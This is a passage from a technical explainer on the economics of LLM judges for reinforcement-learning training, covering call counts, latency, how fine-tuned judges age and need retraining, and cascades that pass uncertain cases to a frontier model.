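Developers can sometimes get a cheaper judge without training one. Together AI trained gpt-oss-120b on 5,407 public pairs in about an hour and a half, and the resulting judge got 186 of 297 test items right, compared with 183 for GPT-5.2. An untrained Qwen3 235B, hosted at a similar price, also got 186.

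### Counting the calls in a training run

The example here is a GRPO run that uses 20,000 prompts once each and samples eight responses per prompt. The table shows how many calls the run needs and how many such runs it takes to break even under the original assumptions.

| How the judge scores eight responses | Calls per run | Frontier cost per run | Runs to break even, new labels | Runs to break even, public pairs |
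|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 160,000 | $1,600 | 36 | 1.4 |
| Each against one reference, both orders | 320,000 | $3,200 | 18 | 0.7 |
| Every pair, one order | 560,000 | $5,600 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Every pair, both orders | 1,120,000 | $11,200 | 5 | 0.2 |

A developer who plans a single pointwise run would therefore not save money by buying 10,000 labels, although better agreement with readers may still justify the expense. A team that trains policies every week could recover the cost within months.

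Rubric-ARM compares each response with one reference, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of responses. With 16 responses per prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls, while comparing each response with the reference in both orders takes 32. The scores are coarser, though. A response gets half a point for each win, so it can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and two good stories that both beat the reference in both orders will tie.

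### Written reasoning and delay

Reasoning is expensive because GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost five times as much per output token as per input token. It is also slow because a language model processes its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning take far longer than a one-word verdict. Rubric-ARROW's speed test, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

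Li and colleagues timed GPT-6 Astra at a median of 1.9 seconds per judgment. JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text, took 0.15 seconds. Models of this kind take longer as they get larger. On a single A100 GPU, Laskar and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds with nine billion parameters and 1.2 seconds with 27 billion.

A training run also has to wait for its slowest calls, because GRPO can't compare the responses in a group until all of them have scores. The slowest 5% of calls took more than 3.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and more than 23 seconds for Qwen3.6 27B on a hosted service, partly because the provider's rate limits forced some of the Qwen calls to retry. At a limit of 200 requests a minute, the 1.12 million calls in the last row of the table would take nearly four days.

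A developer with enough hardware can avoid rate limits, but a reasoning judge needs many GPUs. Liu and colleagues gave the judge and the policy 32 GPUs each for about 120 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the judge's GPUs cost about $7,700. If each of the 1,200 training steps covered 1,024 prompts with eight responses each, that is roughly $0.0008 per judgment.

### How quickly a judge ages

The break-even formula counts the cost of building a judge only once. But policies improve, and a judge trained on older models' responses may be less accurate on those of newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics questions from DeepScaleR and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, all with known answers.

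The responses came from two groups of models. The weak group, which included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems and represented older models. The strong group, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42–50% and represented newer ones. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge couldn't pick the right answer by recognizing a better model's style.

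Singh and colleagues trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) with SFT, with DPO, or with both at once. GPT-4o wrote the judgments they learned from. For mathematics, each judge saw 70,000 training examples. The test was 2,500 pairs on new questions, and a judge had to be right in both orders. Two of the measures are:

future-proofing = old judge's accuracy on newer responses − its accuracy on older responses

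benefit from retraining = retrained judge's accuracy on newer responses − old judge's accuracy on newer responses

The table gives the mathematics results for judges trained with SFT and DPO together.

| Judge | Untrained, newer responses | Old judge, older responses | Old judge, newer responses | Retrained judge, newer responses | Retrained judge, older responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
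| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

The old judges did worse on newer responses in all nine combinations of model and method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Newer models' mistakes are probably harder to spot, which may explain much of the drop, although Singh and colleagues treat it as a failure to generalize. The untrained models also did worse on the newer responses, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges.

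The benefit from retraining is better evidence of ageing, because it compares two judges on the same responses. Retraining helped in all nine cases. SFT alone gained 0.3 to 2.0 points, while the methods that used DPO gained 4.0 to 7.6. On MMLU-Pro the gains were smaller, from 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues also say that larger judges benefit more from retraining, but their mathematics scores don't support this. Ministral 8B had the largest gain, 7.6 points, and with DPO alone Llama 3.1 8B gained more than Mistral 24B.

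An old judge is still far better than an untrained one. On newer responses, the old judges in the table kept between 76% and 87% of the improvement that fresh training would have given. Retraining did little harm on older responses, where the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1, so a developer can usually replace the old judge with the retrained one instead of keeping both.

Updating an old judge worked less well than retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues trained their DPO judges for one more pass over the newer responses, whereas full retraining used three passes. On newer responses, Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.3 points, Mistral 24B gained 0.7 and Ministral 8B gained nothing. All three remained about four points below the fully retrained judges. Singh and colleagues write that this gap nearly disappears for the two Mistral models, which doesn't match their table of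 scores.

New questions sometimes lowered a judge's score more than new responses did. Mistral 24B, trained on newer responses with both methods, scored 81.3% on new responses to its training questions and 71.1% on unseen questions. The untrained model scored about the same on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't harder. The trained judge had probably learned some of the answers to its training questions. Developers who renew a judge should therefore collect new prompts as well as new responses.

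Applying these results to stories is an inference. A story has no answer to memorize, so the loss on new prompts might be smaller. But the labels can also go out of date. Readers who enjoyed the first hundred stories with an unopened letter may be tired of them a year later, and mathematics tests can't measure that change. The evidence from subjective tasks is thin but fairly encouraging. The LitBench and website judges described earlier both kept a lead over prompted models on material newer than their training data, though neither team tested how much retraining would have added.

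### Renewing a judge or relying on a provider

Renewal is another fixed cost. An update that takes 2,000 new labels at $5 each and $2,000 of training costs $12,000, and the judge has to handle 1.3 million calls before the next update to recover that cost.

To decide when to renew the judge, the developer can label a few hundred pairs of recent responses and run both the trained judge and a prompted frontier judge on them. If only the trained judge has become less accurate, it is probably out of date, but if both have, the pairs are probably harder. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, roughly the typical gain from retraining with DPO, so this test will detect only a large decline.

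A frontier judge improves without any of this work. In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, rose from 71.7% with GPT-4.1 to 93.1% with GPT-6 Astra. On the more general pairs of RewardBench, it rose only from 90.9% to 92.5%, and a trained Skywork model with eight billion parameters scored 94.0%. Waiting for a better frontier model is therefore a good plan for judging correctness but a weaker one for judging preference. Prices can also fall while the developer waits, and each cut raises the number of calls a trained judge needs to break even. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did.

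But the developer has no control over these changes. According to Anthropic's page, Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to customers for a period, and many queries about biology and cybersecurity go to an Opus model instead of Fable 5.2. A developer who grades biology answers may therefore be using two judges without intending to. Some changes are small. When Li and colleagues ran JEV again in a later round of data collection, seven of its 350 JudgeBench verdicts changed, and the number it got right changed by one.

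### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can also combine the two. The trained judge handles every case first, and the frontier judge handles only those where the trained judge is uncertain. Researchers call this a cascade. Its cost is:

cost per case = call to the trained judge + share passed on × price of a frontier call

If the trained judge passes 30% of cases to the frontier judge, the average cost per case under the original assumptions is $0.001 + 0.3 × $0.01 = $0.004, which is 60% less than using the frontier judge alone. But the saving per case falls from $0.009 to $0.006, so a judge built with new labels takes 8.7 million calls to break even.

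Li and colleagues tested cascades that ran either JEV or the Skywork reward model first and GPT-6 Astra last. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2 and passed uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1. The table compares each cascade with using the stronger judge for every case.

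| First judge | Test | Cases passed on | Change in accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | RewardBench | 25% | +1.3 points | 27% of fees |
| JEV | JudgeBench | 65% | −0.7 | 67% of fees |
| JEV | 570 new pairs, run live | 74% | 0.0 | 76% of fees |
| Skywork 8B | RewardBench | 24% | +2.8 | 22% of fees, plus hardware |
| Skywork 8B | JudgeBench | 66% | −6.7 | 66% of fees, plus hardware |
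| Model trained on HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 43% | −0.7 | 55% of running time |
| Model trained on HelpSteer2 | RM-Bench | 44% | −6.2 | 53% of running time |

Cascades save the most money when the first judge is already good, and they can then beat the stronger judge because the two make different mistakes. They don't help when the first judge is confidently wrong. With Skywork as the first judge, the cascade sent two thirds of the JudgeBench pairs to the stronger judge and still lost 6.7 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports larger savings on some tasks. Across its seven sets of rubric judgments, a cascade matched the best language-model judge at 5.6% to 46.8% of the cost.

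Most of these tests have fairly objective answers, and confidence may be a worse guide to taste. Laskar and colleagues measured how well three models' confidence separated right from wrong verdicts in pairwise comparisons, using another language model's verdicts as the reference. The scores were only 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tests against human preferences are somewhat more encouraging. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trained a separate confidence estimator and aimed for 85% agreement with people. Its cascade met such targets more reliably than the alternatives, and weaker models made most of the judgments on Chatbot Arena data. Relying on GPT-4's own confidence never met the target on two of the four datasets.

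A frontier model can help when a judge is uncertain because a pair is unlike anything in its training data. The judge's prediction is then unreliable, and a second opinion may be useful. But if readers split almost evenly over two stories, a good judge should give each about a 50% chance of being preferred, and a stronger model has no right answer to find. Xu and colleagues therefore send pairs to a frontier model according to how far they lie from the training data. On RM-Bench this gave 81.9% accuracy, compared with 77.1% when they chose the same number of pairs at random.

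They also used the cascade as a reward, comparing four responses to each prompt. Sending 18% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 28.1 to 29.8, while sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5. These gains are small, and without a run that sent every pair to DeepSeek-R1, it's unclear how much larger they could have been.

The developer has to set the threshold for passing cases on with labels from the task itself. Li and colleagues run both judges on about 100 labelled cases and score each case +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the frontier judge is right, and 0 otherwise. They then choose the cheapest threshold that satisfies:

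average − 1.645 × standard deviation / √(number of cases) ≥ −0.02

This makes a loss of more than two points unlikely. In their simulations, the risk of such a loss was about 5%, compared with about 45% when they looked only at the average. At $5 a label, the 100 cases cost $500.

The developer can also send uncertain cases to human annotators, but labeling many of them is expensive. Sending 1% of a run's 160,000 scores to annotators would cost $8,000, five times as much as having a frontier model score the whole run at $0.01 a call. The developer can afford to have a few hundred uncertain pairs labeled between runs and can add them to the training data for the next version of the judge. The test set still needs randomly chosen pairs, because testing a judge only on the cases it was least certain about would make it look worse than it is.
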